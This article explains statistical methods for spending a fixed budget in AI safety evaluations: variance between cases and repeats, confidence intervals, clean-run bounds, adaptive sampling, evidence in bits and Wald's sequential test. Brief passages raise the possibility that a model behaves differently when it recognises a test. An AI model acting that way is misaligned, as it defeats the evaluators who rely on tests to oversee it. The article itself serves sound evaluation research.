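# Adaptive allocation of a fixed budget in AI safety evaluation

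## How a safety test spends its budget

A safety evaluation of an AI system is an experiment in which an evaluator puts the system into chosen situations and records how often it behaves unsafely or succeeds at something dangerous. AI developers run these experiments before they release a model, and government institutes and independent researchers run their own. Each trial costs money, so the evaluator can't afford every trial that would be useful. Adaptive allocation means using the early results to decide how to spend the rest of the budget. The usual alternative is uniform sampling, which gives every situation the same number of trials, or the same chance of being picked for each trial, regardless of earlier results.

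### Cases, runs and judges

A case is one prompt, task or scenario in the test set. A run is one execution of the system on one case; researchers also call it a trial, rollout or generation. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, scores each run. A failure is a run that the judge scores as unsafe or as breaking a stated requirement. The failure rate is the probability that a run fails, and it can be defined for one case, a group of cases or a stated mix of cases.

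Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran a test of this form on four small open-weight language models, using 876 harmful requests from two public collections. Each model received every request twenty times across four randomness settings, for a total of 70,080 runs. Another language model, the judge, labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A second judge also labeled the responses of two of the four models and agreed with the first on 89.1% of the labels. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed between runs for 32% of requests under one judge and 27.3% under the other.

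More runs do not resolve a disagreement of that kind. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes errors that shrink with more data, such as those from the choice of cases and from repeats, from the effect of the scoring method, which does not shrink within a given design. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe runs will produce a failure rate of about 2% for a perfectly safe system, whether it scores a thousand runs or a million. Calibrating the judge is a partial remedy. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Feng and colleagues (2026) showed how to do this for an imperfect AI judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a tolerance.

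The budget is the total that the evaluator may spend on runs and judging. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 runs of AI agents (systems that act over many steps, usually with tools) on nine benchmarks. That is a little under two dollars a run, and running everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000. Some runs cost far more. On PaperBench, where agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, one attempt at one paper costs about $400, and judging it costs another $66. Using a stronger model as the judge would raise the judging cost to about $830. These benchmarks measure capability, but a safety test of an agent also requires spending on runs and judging.

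Evaluators with a fixed budget must decide which cases to run, how many times to repeat each one, and when to stop. Stopping early requires separate rules, described later. How to divide the budget between more cases and more repeats depends on how much results vary and why.

### Why repeats of one case differ

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally choosing each token at random from a set of likely ones. The model can therefore refuse a request on one run and comply with the same request on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so in principle repeating a request should produce the same output every time.

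In practice, repeated runs still differ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software tasks. The benchmark score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. They point to the software and hardware that run the model, where rounding, parallel computation and the grouping of requests can change a result slightly. An agent's environment, such as the timing of its tools, also adds variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and because each step builds on the text before it, a small early difference could grow into a different strategy.

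Larsen found the same thing in single responses. Across five repeats, 5 to 12% of requests changed label at temperature zero, depending on the model, and 13 to 24% did at temperature one. For one model at temperature zero, 81 requests changed label, at least nine of them solely because of inconsistent judging.

### New cases or more repeats

Much of the current work on error bars for language models goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller treated the cases in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool, and split the uncertainty of the average score into the part due to which cases were drawn and the part due to randomness between runs.

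Suppose that case *i* has failure rate *p<sub>i</sub>*. Across the pool these rates have some average and some variance *B*, the between-case variance, which is large when the system handles some requests well and others badly. One run on case *i* gives a 1 for a failure and a 0 otherwise, and so scatters around *p<sub>i</sub>* with variance *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). The average of that quantity over the pool is *W*, the within-case variance. Averaging *k* runs on the same case divides *W* by *k* but leaves *B* untouched, since all *k* runs share one failure rate. The result for a single case therefore has variance *B* + *W*/*k*. Averaging over *m* independently drawn cases divides the whole by *m*:

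variance of the average = *B*/*m* + *W*/(*mk*)

The within-case part depends only on the total number of runs, *mk*. The between-case part depends only on the number of cases, so repeats don't reduce it. The table assumes a budget of 100 runs with *B* = 0.04 and *W* = 0.10, which would fit a system with an average failure rate of about 17%. The last column shows the standard error, which is the square root of the variance and gives the typical distance between the estimate and the true value.

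| Cases | Runs per case | Between-case part | Within-case part | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | 0.0018 | 4.2 points |
| 20 | 5 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 5.5 points |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0400 | 0.0010 | 0.0410 | 20.2 points |

Even with unlimited repeats, the twenty-case design would estimate the average less precisely than a hundred cases run once, because its between-case variance of 0.0020 already exceeds the total variance of the hundred-case design. New cases are therefore better than repeats for estimating an average when both use the same amount of the budget.

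Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both components for 16 models on 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, which left little variation between runs for repetition to average out. Even infinitely many repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model. Repetition would help more on a test with more borderline cases, or at a temperature higher than the 0.3 used in this study. New cases may also cost more than repeats, because someone has to write and check them. On these problems, repetition became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. A later section covers methods for dividing a budget on that basis.

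The formula applies when the evaluator wants to generalise to the pool. If only the cases in the test set matter, and all of them have been run, the between-case part drops out, leaving *W*/(*mk*). When Zhou and colleagues treated every run as an independent observation, the resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

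The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which is false when groups of cases are related. In one reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Safety test sets often contain several paraphrases of the same request, and fifty paraphrases of five requests provide much less information than fifty separate requests. *A Calibrated Instrument* accounts for this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, to estimate uncertainty.

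Repeats are more useful when comparing two systems. If both run on the same cases, a case that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so taking the difference case by case cancels much of the between-case variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that run-to-run noise is typically the larger part of the remaining variance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing the results and averaging over repeats cut the smallest detectable difference between two typical models from about 11 points to between 2 and 4. New cases would also reduce this noise, but once the evaluator has run every case in the test set, they can only add repeats. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired analysis to more than two models.

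### How much ten attempts can establish

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a report on a language model from Anthropic. In one test, "The Last Ones", the model had to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10.

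This test measures a dangerous capability, not misbehaviour, because AISI had explicitly told the model to attack the network. The statistics are the same as for a failure rate, with completed attacks counted instead of failures.

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions of the experiment. The exact version, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains the rates compatible with the observed count. If the true rate were about 7%, three or more completions in ten attempts would happen 2.5% of the time, and if it were about 65%, three or fewer would be equally unusual. The interval for 3 of 10 therefore runs from about 7% to 65%, and the one for 6 of 10 from about 26% to 88%.

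The two intervals overlap widely. If both versions had the same chance of success, nine completions would be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. So the completion counts on "The Last Ones" are weak evidence that the newer version is better. AISI had other evidence for that view, since the newer version also finished a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that attack before.

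Ten attempts at one simulation test only one case. The intervals cover run-to-run variation on "The Last Ones", with no active defenders and a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, but not variation between networks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents on a single task, notes that designs with many tasks and few attempts per task answer a different question from its own. AISI accounts for both sources of variation in its larger suite of short cyber tasks by resampling tasks as well as runs to compute error bands.

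The choice of interval matters for small tests. The common textbook formula takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and assumes the average is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked it on simulated tests with known answers. With 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. When every run has the same outcome, the formula gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that stays accurate in small samples, or a Bayesian interval over the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary.

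### When no run fails

Safety tests often end without a failure, and the rule of three then gives a quick upper bound on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, so 300 runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 1%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to collections of harmful prompts and credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. She finds that if certification requires 299 prompts without a failure, a system with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of being wrongly certified.

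The bound depends on how many separate cases the 300 runs covered. Suppose that a system always fails on 2% of the cases in the pool and never on the rest. A test of 300 separate cases would miss the problem about 0.2% of the time. A test of 30 cases with ten runs each would miss it about 55% of the time. In both tests, a miss would produce the same result of 300 clean runs. Kaur adds that the failure rate always depends on the prompts and the scoring rule as well as the model. A stricter judge would count more failures in the same responses.

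A Bayesian analysis gives similar numbers, and later sections use it because it is easy to update after every run. The evaluator starts with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, usually Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* failures and *c* clean runs, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*). For April's 3 completions and 7 incomplete attempts, this is Beta(4, 8), which has a mean of 4/12, or 33%, and 95% of its probability between about 11% and 61%. An eleventh attempt would add 1 to either *s* or *c*. After 300 clean runs, the posterior is Beta(1, 301), which has 95% of its probability below 1%, in agreement with the rule of three.

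### Why uniform sampling is the default

In uniform sampling, the evaluator fixes the cases and the number of repeats in advance, so they know the cost before the first run, and anyone can check afterwards whether the test followed the plan. AISI's published charts for the most recent models show averages over five runs for the short cyber tasks and ten for "The Last Ones".

The evaluator can also send all the runs at once, because none depends on the result of another. Zhou and colleagues submitted the five runs of each problem as independent requests in a single batch. For agents that work for hours on one case, waiting for each result before choosing the next run could stretch a test from a day to several weeks.

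Finally, the plain average is unbiased for the test set, meaning that over many repetitions of the test it would neither overstate nor understate the average failure rate of those cases. This holds without any model of how the system behaves, but the average can become biased once early results influence the choice of later runs. Suppose two cases have failure rates of 10% and 50%. Ten runs on each give the correct expected average of 30%. If the evaluator sees early failures on the worse case and gives it fifteen of the twenty runs, the expected average rises to 40%. Reweighting can correct this if the evaluator has recorded how the runs were chosen.

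Despite these advantages, uniform sampling uses many runs on cases with a predictable outcome. In Larsen's test, Llama 3.1 8B received the same label in all twenty runs on 68% of the requests.

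## What counts as safety information

Whether adaptive allocation beats uniform sampling depends on the target quantity, which is what the evaluator wants to find out. Suppose that two evaluators test the same system on the same ten cases, with 100 runs each. One case fails 80% of the time and each of the other nine fails 2% of the time, but neither evaluator knows this. The uniform evaluator runs every case ten times. The adaptive evaluator runs every case twice, sees the bad case fail, and spends the remaining 80 runs on it. (Two opening runs would miss the bad case 4% of the time.)

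### Five target quantities

Safety evaluators commonly want one of five things:

- The average failure rate is the chance that a run fails on a case drawn from a stated mix. With equal weight on the ten cases, it is 9.8%.
- The number of cases above a risk threshold is how many cases fail more often than some limit. With a limit of 40%, the answer is one.
- The worst case is the highest failure rate of any case, here 80%.
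- The existence of a failing region is a yes-or-no question: does any group of related cases fail more often than the limit? If each case stands for a region of its own, the answer is yes.
- The severity-weighted count is the number of failures found, with each failure multiplied by a score for how much harm it would do. It has no true value to estimate, because it depends on how the evaluator spends the runs.

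The table compares the two evaluators on each target, with all failures counted as equally severe.

| Target quantity | Uniform evaluator | Adaptive evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | Standard error of 1.8 points | Standard error of 3.0 points |
| Cases above 40% | Can usually rule out the other nine | Can't rule out any of the other nine |
| Worst case | Standard error of 12.6 points for the bad case | Standard error of 4.4 points for the bad case |
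| Existence of a failing region | Yes, after 100 runs | Yes, after about 30 runs |
| Failures found | About 10 | About 66 |

The adaptive evaluator's figure for the average weights the ten cases' failure rates equally. Reporting the share of all runs that failed would give about 66% instead of 9.8%. Even with equal weights, the estimate is less precise than one from ten runs per case, because nine of the cases get only two runs each. Giving the bad case about 24 runs and the others eight or nine each would improve on ten runs per case, reducing the standard error of the average to 1.7 points.

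For the threshold count, the evaluator has to show that the good cases are below the limit as well as find the bad one. Ten clean runs put a 95% upper bound of 26% on a case's failure rate, and ten runs with one failure put it at 39%, so either result places the case below the 40% limit. After two clean runs, the bound is 78%, which is too high. A stricter limit of 10% would take 29 clean runs per case, or 261 for all nine.

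Evaluating the worst case requires measuring its failure rate and showing that no other case has a higher one. The adaptive evaluator measures the bad case's failure rate much more precisely, but hasn't shown that this case is the worst, since any of the others could still have a failure rate as high as 78%.

Showing that a failing region exists takes the fewest runs. After the 20 opening runs, the adaptive evaluator can run the suspect case ten more times. If its true failure rate were 40%, eight or more of those ten runs would fail only about 1% of the time. That leaves 70 runs for other uses. Showing that no failing region exists takes more runs because it requires clean results from every region. A later section covers formal tests for failing regions.

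*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines similar quantities for a deployed model that will receive many requests: the highest failure rate among the requests, the share of requests whose failure rate is above a threshold, and the chance that at least one request produces a failure. That chance can be high even if no individual request is especially risky. For example, if 10,000 requests each have a 0.05% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is over 99%.

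Whether a system can fail is a different question from how often it fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. With one response per request at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each produced a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 responses per request at temperature one, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose to 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen. This measure is very sensitive to judging errors, though. A judge that wrongly flagged an average of one safe response in 10,000 would make the model appear to fail on about 63% of requests even if it never did.

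### Repeated failures

The adaptive evaluator finds more than six times as many failures as the uniform evaluator, but nearly all of them come from the same case. Suppose this case has failed nine times and passed twice. Starting from a Beta(1, 1) distribution, the evaluator estimates its failure rate at 77% and the probability that the rate is above 40% at 99.7%. A tenth failure raises these figures to 79% and 99.9%. A failure in one of the other cases, after two clean runs, would also add one to the count of failures, but it would raise the probability that that case's rate is above 40% from 22% to 48%.

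A tenth failure can still be useful if the developer reads the transcript and finds a new cause, but a count of failures does not distinguish it from one with the same cause as the first nine. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) score their method for testing agents by a severity-weighted count of failures, and acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more varied or informative ones.

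A study from Delft University of Technology and the University of Naples measured the trade-off between finding failures and estimating accuracy (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*). It compared seven ways of choosing which inputs to label, using three datasets for classifying text as positive or negative. It tested DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, and counted a failure whenever the model misclassified a text. Several methods favoured inputs the model was unsure about, and some of these then reweighted the results to correct the accuracy estimate.

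On a dataset of 50,000 film reviews, 200 randomly chosen inputs exposed about 22 failures on average, and random sampling was among the best methods for estimating accuracy. DeepEST, an adaptive method that reweights its results, exposed about 76 failures when guided by the model's confidence. A method that grouped the inputs by confidence and sampled within each group exposed about 79, but its accuracy estimates were much worse than those of all the other methods. Asgari and colleagues judged DeepEST to be one of the best compromises, so an evaluator who reweights properly can find several times as many failures as with random sampling without making the accuracy estimate much worse.

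Some of the failure counts include repeats. One method can select the same input more than once, and it averaged 350.5 failures in 800 tests on the smallest dataset. DistilBERT mislabels about 141 of the 1,821 inputs in that dataset, so at least 209 of those failures were repeats. DeepEST never selects an input twice, and found about 75 failures with the same budget.

These results may not carry over to safety tests of current systems. Asgari and colleagues tested one old model on a simple task, where it failed on roughly one input in ten. They also needed the model's confidence on every input before choosing which ones to label. Getting this takes little compute for a small classifier, but the method would save little if running the system used most of the budget.

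### How much a clean result can prove

Some evaluators need to know whether a system is safe enough, rather than its exact failure rate. Kaur treats this as a choice between two hypotheses: the system is unsafe and has failure rate *p*<sub>1</sub>, or it is acceptable and has a lower failure rate *p*<sub>0</sub>. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability under the unsafe hypothesis divided by its probability under the acceptable one. Multiplying the evaluator's earlier odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. For *n* runs without a failure, the likelihood ratio is:

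[(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>

Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits, as the absolute value of the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. One bit doubles or halves the odds. The evidential ceiling is the most bits that any single result of the test could provide within its budget, and it has separate values for evidence of safety and evidence of danger. When the evaluator runs a fixed set of prompts, the ceiling for safety is the number of bits a clean result provides. Rescoring or summarizing the same results cannot raise it.

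The table gives Kaur's values for a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. In each row, the acceptable system fails half as often as the unsafe one.

| Failure rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 3.779 bits for the safer hypothesis | 2.772 bits for the safer hypothesis |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.375 bits for the safer hypothesis | 0.625 bits for the unsafe hypothesis |
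| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.038 bits for the safer hypothesis | 0.963 bits for the unsafe hypothesis |

Suppose the evaluator initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to about 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability falls only to about 44%, because even an unsafe system would probably have passed.

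A clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the unsafe rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence below that. In the 1% row, however, both results favour the safer hypothesis, because a system with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 runs, not once. These comparisons apply only when choosing between two failure rates. If the question is whether the system can produce a particular harmful output at all, one reproduced failure answers it, and a clean result provides almost no evidence.

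The number of runs needed is roughly inversely proportional to the unsafe rate. To reduce the odds of the unsafe hypothesis by a factor of ten, an evaluator needs 458 clean runs when the unsafe rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1%, and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. With a limit of 100,000 runs, a clean result can't halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%.

These calculations assume that the runs are nearly independent and that the scoring rule stays the same. If prompts come in families of ten and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. A stricter judge can make rare failures common enough to test for.

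### Distinguishing safe systems from unsafe ones

The same formula applies to red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave. Kaur replaces the two failure rates with the probability that the attack succeeds against an unsafe system, *q*<sub>1</sub>, and the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one, *q*<sub>0</sub>. She uses invented values to show how much *q*<sub>0</sub> matters.

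If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed attack provides 3.17 bits of evidence for safety. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean runs to get the same evidence if unsafe systems respond harmfully 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05%. If the attack succeeds against 90% of both kinds of system, neither outcome provides any evidence. This could happen if the judge flags harmless responses to the attack, or if the attack leads even a careful system to say something that looks harmful out of context.

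An evaluator who reports only how often attacks succeed therefore leaves out half of what a reader needs to interpret the result. To estimate *q*<sub>1</sub>, the evaluator can try the attack on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Estimating *q*<sub>0</sub> requires a model known to be acceptable, and acceptability is harder to establish. Both estimates can mislead if the system under test behaves differently when it recognises a test.

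Adaptive testing also changes what counts as one trial. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and bases each on the response to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because the prompts are not independent. A second trial would need a fresh start with a different operator or random seed. Counting each prompt as a trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence from a campaign that found nothing.

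Kaur leaves open whether adaptive attacks can avoid the steep growth in the number of runs needed to find rarer failures. A search that learns from near misses might find a one-in-a-million failure in far fewer than a million runs. But if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, every run reflects that strategy, so additional runs provide less new information. She suspects this second effect would tighten the limits, but she has not proved it.

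### Information per dollar

Information per dollar is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the target quantity, divided by everything the evaluator spends to achieve it. The unit of information depends on the target, and could be bits for a choice between two hypotheses or the reduction in standard error for an average. The fairest way to compare two methods is therefore by how much the evaluator would have to spend on each to reach the same precision on the same target.

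By this measure, the adaptive evaluator in the ten-case example estimated the average failure rate inefficiently. Uniform sampling would have reached the same standard error with about 37 runs instead of 100. But uniform sampling would have needed 820 runs to measure the bad case as precisely as the adaptive evaluator did.

Besides runs and judging, the evaluator pays for engineers to build and check the adaptive method, and sometimes for a surrogate, a cheap model that predicts how the system will do on cases not yet run or judged. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's figures for failures found per dollar include only the cost of the simulated user that talks to the agent, because their records did not consistently include the agent's cost.

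The engineering cost matters most when runs are cheap. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, at several hundred dollars. Halving that would not pay for a day of an engineer's time unless the evaluator reused the method for many tests. At Hugging Face's prices for PaperBench, running 50 attempts instead of 100 would save about $23,000. If the evaluator used a stronger model as the judge, judging would make up about two thirds of the cost of each attempt, so judging fewer attempts could save a lot even if the number of attempts stayed the same.

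Searching for failures can also use more runs than measuring them. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes a search for simulated users whose behaviour makes agents fail. Its experiments used about 32,611 runs for searching and 18,986 for testing the results on separate tasks, so counting only the final tests would leave out more than 60% of the runs. These totals include comparisons between versions of the method, and the split might be different in a single evaluation.

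### The cost of waiting

Adaptive methods take longer because some runs can't start until others have finished. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) ran an agent ten times on each of 361 tasks, using four servers that could each support 40 simulated computers at once. All 3,610 runs finished in just under 16 hours. If the runs took 15 minutes each and were done one at a time, they would take more than five weeks.

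The evaluator can recover much of this time by running cases in batches and updating the plan after each batch. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) offers a simple model of the delay. It concerns generating several answers and keeping the best one, but the arithmetic also works for a safety test. Part of the time for a batch is fixed, and the rest, a share *β*, grows with the number of runs in it. If a single batch containing the whole budget takes one unit of time, dividing it into *k* equal batches takes:

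*k*(1 − *β*) + *β*

If all the runs can happen at once, *β* is 0 and splitting them into five batches takes five times as long as running them in one. If the hardware can only process runs one after another, *β* is 1 and splitting them into batches adds no time. When *β* is 0.5, five batches take three times as long as a single batch, and updating after each of 100 runs takes about 50 times as long.

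An evaluator limited to 20 parallel runs must split 100 runs into five batches anyway, so updating the plan between batches adds little delay beyond waiting for the slowest run in each. The result of one run can't inform the choice of others in the same batch, but this is often a small loss. The adaptive evaluator in the ten-case example needed only two batches, one of 20 runs and one of 80.

The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) also points out that adaptive testing gives different systems different tests, which makes their results harder to compare and reproduce. An evaluator who wants to compare several systems may need to reserve part of the budget for cases that all of them run.

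### Runs that could change a decision

A run is worth doing only if its result, alone or together with later results, could change what someone does. Suppose a developer will delay a release if any case fails more than 40% of the time. Once the adaptive evaluator has established that the bad case fails more often than that, another 70 runs on it will not change the decision. They might help someone decide whether a proposed fix has worked, but the evaluator would then need to run the fixed system.

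Kaur's framework can show in advance whether a test could affect a release. Let *L* be the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Release is the better choice when the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1/*L*. If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds, the evidence must reduce the odds by a factor of 100 to justify release. If an unsafe system fails 1% of runs and a safe one fails 0.5%, that requires 915 runs without a failure.

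A test of 520 prompts could reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of about 14 at most. The regulator would therefore delay the release whatever the test found, and the test would be worth running only if other evidence could lower the odds enough to justify release. If an unsafe release were only ten times as bad as a delay, 458 clean runs would be enough to justify release, so the 520-prompt test could change the decision.

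## Rules for stopping early

In the last example, 458 clean runs were enough to justify release. An evaluator with 520 prompts might want to stop there and use the other 62 runs for something else. A stopping rule determines when testing ends based on the results so far. The evaluator needs to choose it carefully, because a conclusion that would be sound after a planned number of runs can be unsound if the number of runs depended on the results.

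### Fixed confidence and fixed budget

In a fixed-confidence problem, the evaluator sets an acceptable error rate and tries to reach it in as few runs as possible. The number of runs is hard to predict, since a very good or very bad system needs few and a borderline one needs many. In a fixed-budget problem, the evaluator has a set number of runs and tries to learn as much as possible from them, whatever error rate results. A rule can't guarantee both a 5% error rate and an end after 100 runs unless 100 runs are enough to reach that error rate.

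Most safety evaluations have a fixed total budget and many questions to answer, such as whether the failure rate is too high in each of ten regions. Using a fixed-confidence rule for each question helps allocate that budget, because runs that the easy questions don't need can go to harder ones or to questions that weren't in the original plan.

### Repeated looks at a significance test

An ordinary significance test rejects a hypothesis if results at least as extreme as those observed would occur less than 5% of the time when the hypothesis is true. If the evaluator fixes the number of runs beforehand and tests once, the test will reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time.

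Suppose instead that the evaluator tests at the 5% level after 100 runs and, if the result is not significant, adds another 100 and tests again. A true hypothesis can now trigger a false alarm at either test. Because the second test includes the first 100 runs, the total chance of a false alarm is about 8.3%, rather than the nearly 10% it would be if the tests were independent. *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) gives the standard figures for normally distributed measurements and equally spaced tests. The false alarm rate is 14.2% with five tests, 19.3% with ten and 24.8% with twenty. With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is eventually certain.

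Confidence intervals have the same problem. A developer who keeps testing until the interval falls below a safety limit, and then stops, will certify too many unsafe systems. An evaluator who decides in advance when to check the results can compensate by using a stricter significance threshold at each check. With five checks, a threshold of about 1.6% each time keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

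### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s, for quality control, that allows a look after every run. It chooses between two failure rates, a lower rate *p*<sub>0</sub> and a higher rate *p*<sub>1</sub>. After *s* failures and *c* clean runs, the likelihood ratio is:

Λ = (*p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*s*</sup> × [(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>*c*</sup>

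This is the ratio Kaur used for clean results, with failures added. The test continues while Λ is between a lower boundary *B* and an upper boundary *A*. It accepts the higher rate if Λ reaches *A* and the lower rate if Λ falls to *B*.

To find the boundaries, let *α* be the chance of accepting the higher rate when the lower one is true, and *β* the chance of the opposite error. Every sequence of results that ends at the upper boundary is at least *A* times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one. Adding up all these sequences gives 1 − *β* ≥ *Aα*. The same argument at the lower boundary gives *β* ≤ *B*(1 − *α*). Wald treated both as equalities and set:

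*A* = (1 − *β*)/*α* and *B* = *β*/(1 − *α*)

For failure rates of 1% and 5%, with a 5% chance of each kind of error, *A* is 19 and *B* is 1/19. Each failure multiplies Λ by 5, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If every run is clean, Λ first falls below 1/19 at run 72, and the test accepts the lower rate. If two of the first eight runs fail, Λ reaches at least 19.5, and the test accepts the higher rate. If the second failure comes at run nine, Λ is only 18.7 and testing continues.

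| Failures so far | Accept 5% if the latest failure came by run | Accept 1% on reaching run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
| 1 | – | 112 |
| 2 | 8 | 152 |
| 3 | 48 | 192 |
| 4 | 88 | 232 |

The boundaries are slightly approximate because Λ usually jumps past them. Working through the possible sequences gives a 2.9% chance of accepting 5% when the rate is 1%, and a 5.0% chance of accepting 1% when the rate is 5%. The test takes about 112 runs on average if the rate is 1%, and about 79 if it is 5%.

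The smallest fixed test that keeps both errors within 5% needs 181 runs and concludes that the failure rate is the higher one if five or more runs fail. Its error rates are 3.6% and 4.9%. For ten regions that all fail 1% of the time, the fixed design uses 1,810 runs and Wald's test uses about 1,120 on average. The runs saved would be enough to test six more regions. Sending runs in batches reduces this saving slightly. With batches of 20, a system that never fails passes at run 80 instead of run 72.

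The test saves fewer runs when a system's true rate is between 1% and 5%. If the true rate is 2.5%, the test takes nearly 160 runs on average and has about a one-in-three chance of still being undecided after 181. At that true rate, it accepts 1% slightly more than half the time. Accepting 1% therefore means only that the results fit 1% much better than 5%.

Like the earlier calculations, this one assumes that cases are drawn independently. If the easiest cases happened to come first in the file, 72 clean runs on them would provide very little evidence about the rest.

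### When the budget runs out first

Suppose the evaluator can do only 100 runs. Wald's test would still be undecided after them 49% of the time if the true rate were 1%, and 28% of the time if it were 5%. The simplest response is to report that the test was undecided and give the likelihood ratio. For example, one failure in 100 runs gives a Λ of 0.084, which favours the lower rate by about 12 to 1 but falls short of the required 19 to 1.

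If someone needs a decision at run 100, the evaluator could accept whichever rate fits the results better, which is 5% if three or more runs have failed and 1% otherwise. This would raise the chance of wrongly accepting 5% from 2.9% to 7.9%, and the chance of wrongly accepting 1% from 5.0% to 12.2%.

A cautious developer might instead treat an undecided test as a failed one. A system with a 5% failure rate would then pass only 2.5% of the time, but this policy would also hold back a system with a 1% failure rate just over half the time. The evaluator should choose between these policies before testing begins, because choosing after seeing the results would add another uncontrolled look at the data.

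### Evidence that stays valid at every look

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most one no matter when the evaluator stops. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis before each run. If the hypothesis is true, the bets give the gambler no advantage, so no betting strategy or choice of when to leave can raise the expected wealth above one dollar.

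Ville's inequality turns this into an error rate. If *W*<sub>*t*</sub> is the wealth after *t* runs and the hypothesis is true, then for any *α* between 0 and 1:

P(*W*<sub>*t*</sub> ≥ 1/*α* for some *t*) ≤ *α*

The chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches twenty dollars is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. To see why, suppose the gambler leaves on first reaching twenty dollars. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the expected wealth on leaving would be above one dollar, but in this game it can't be more than one dollar.

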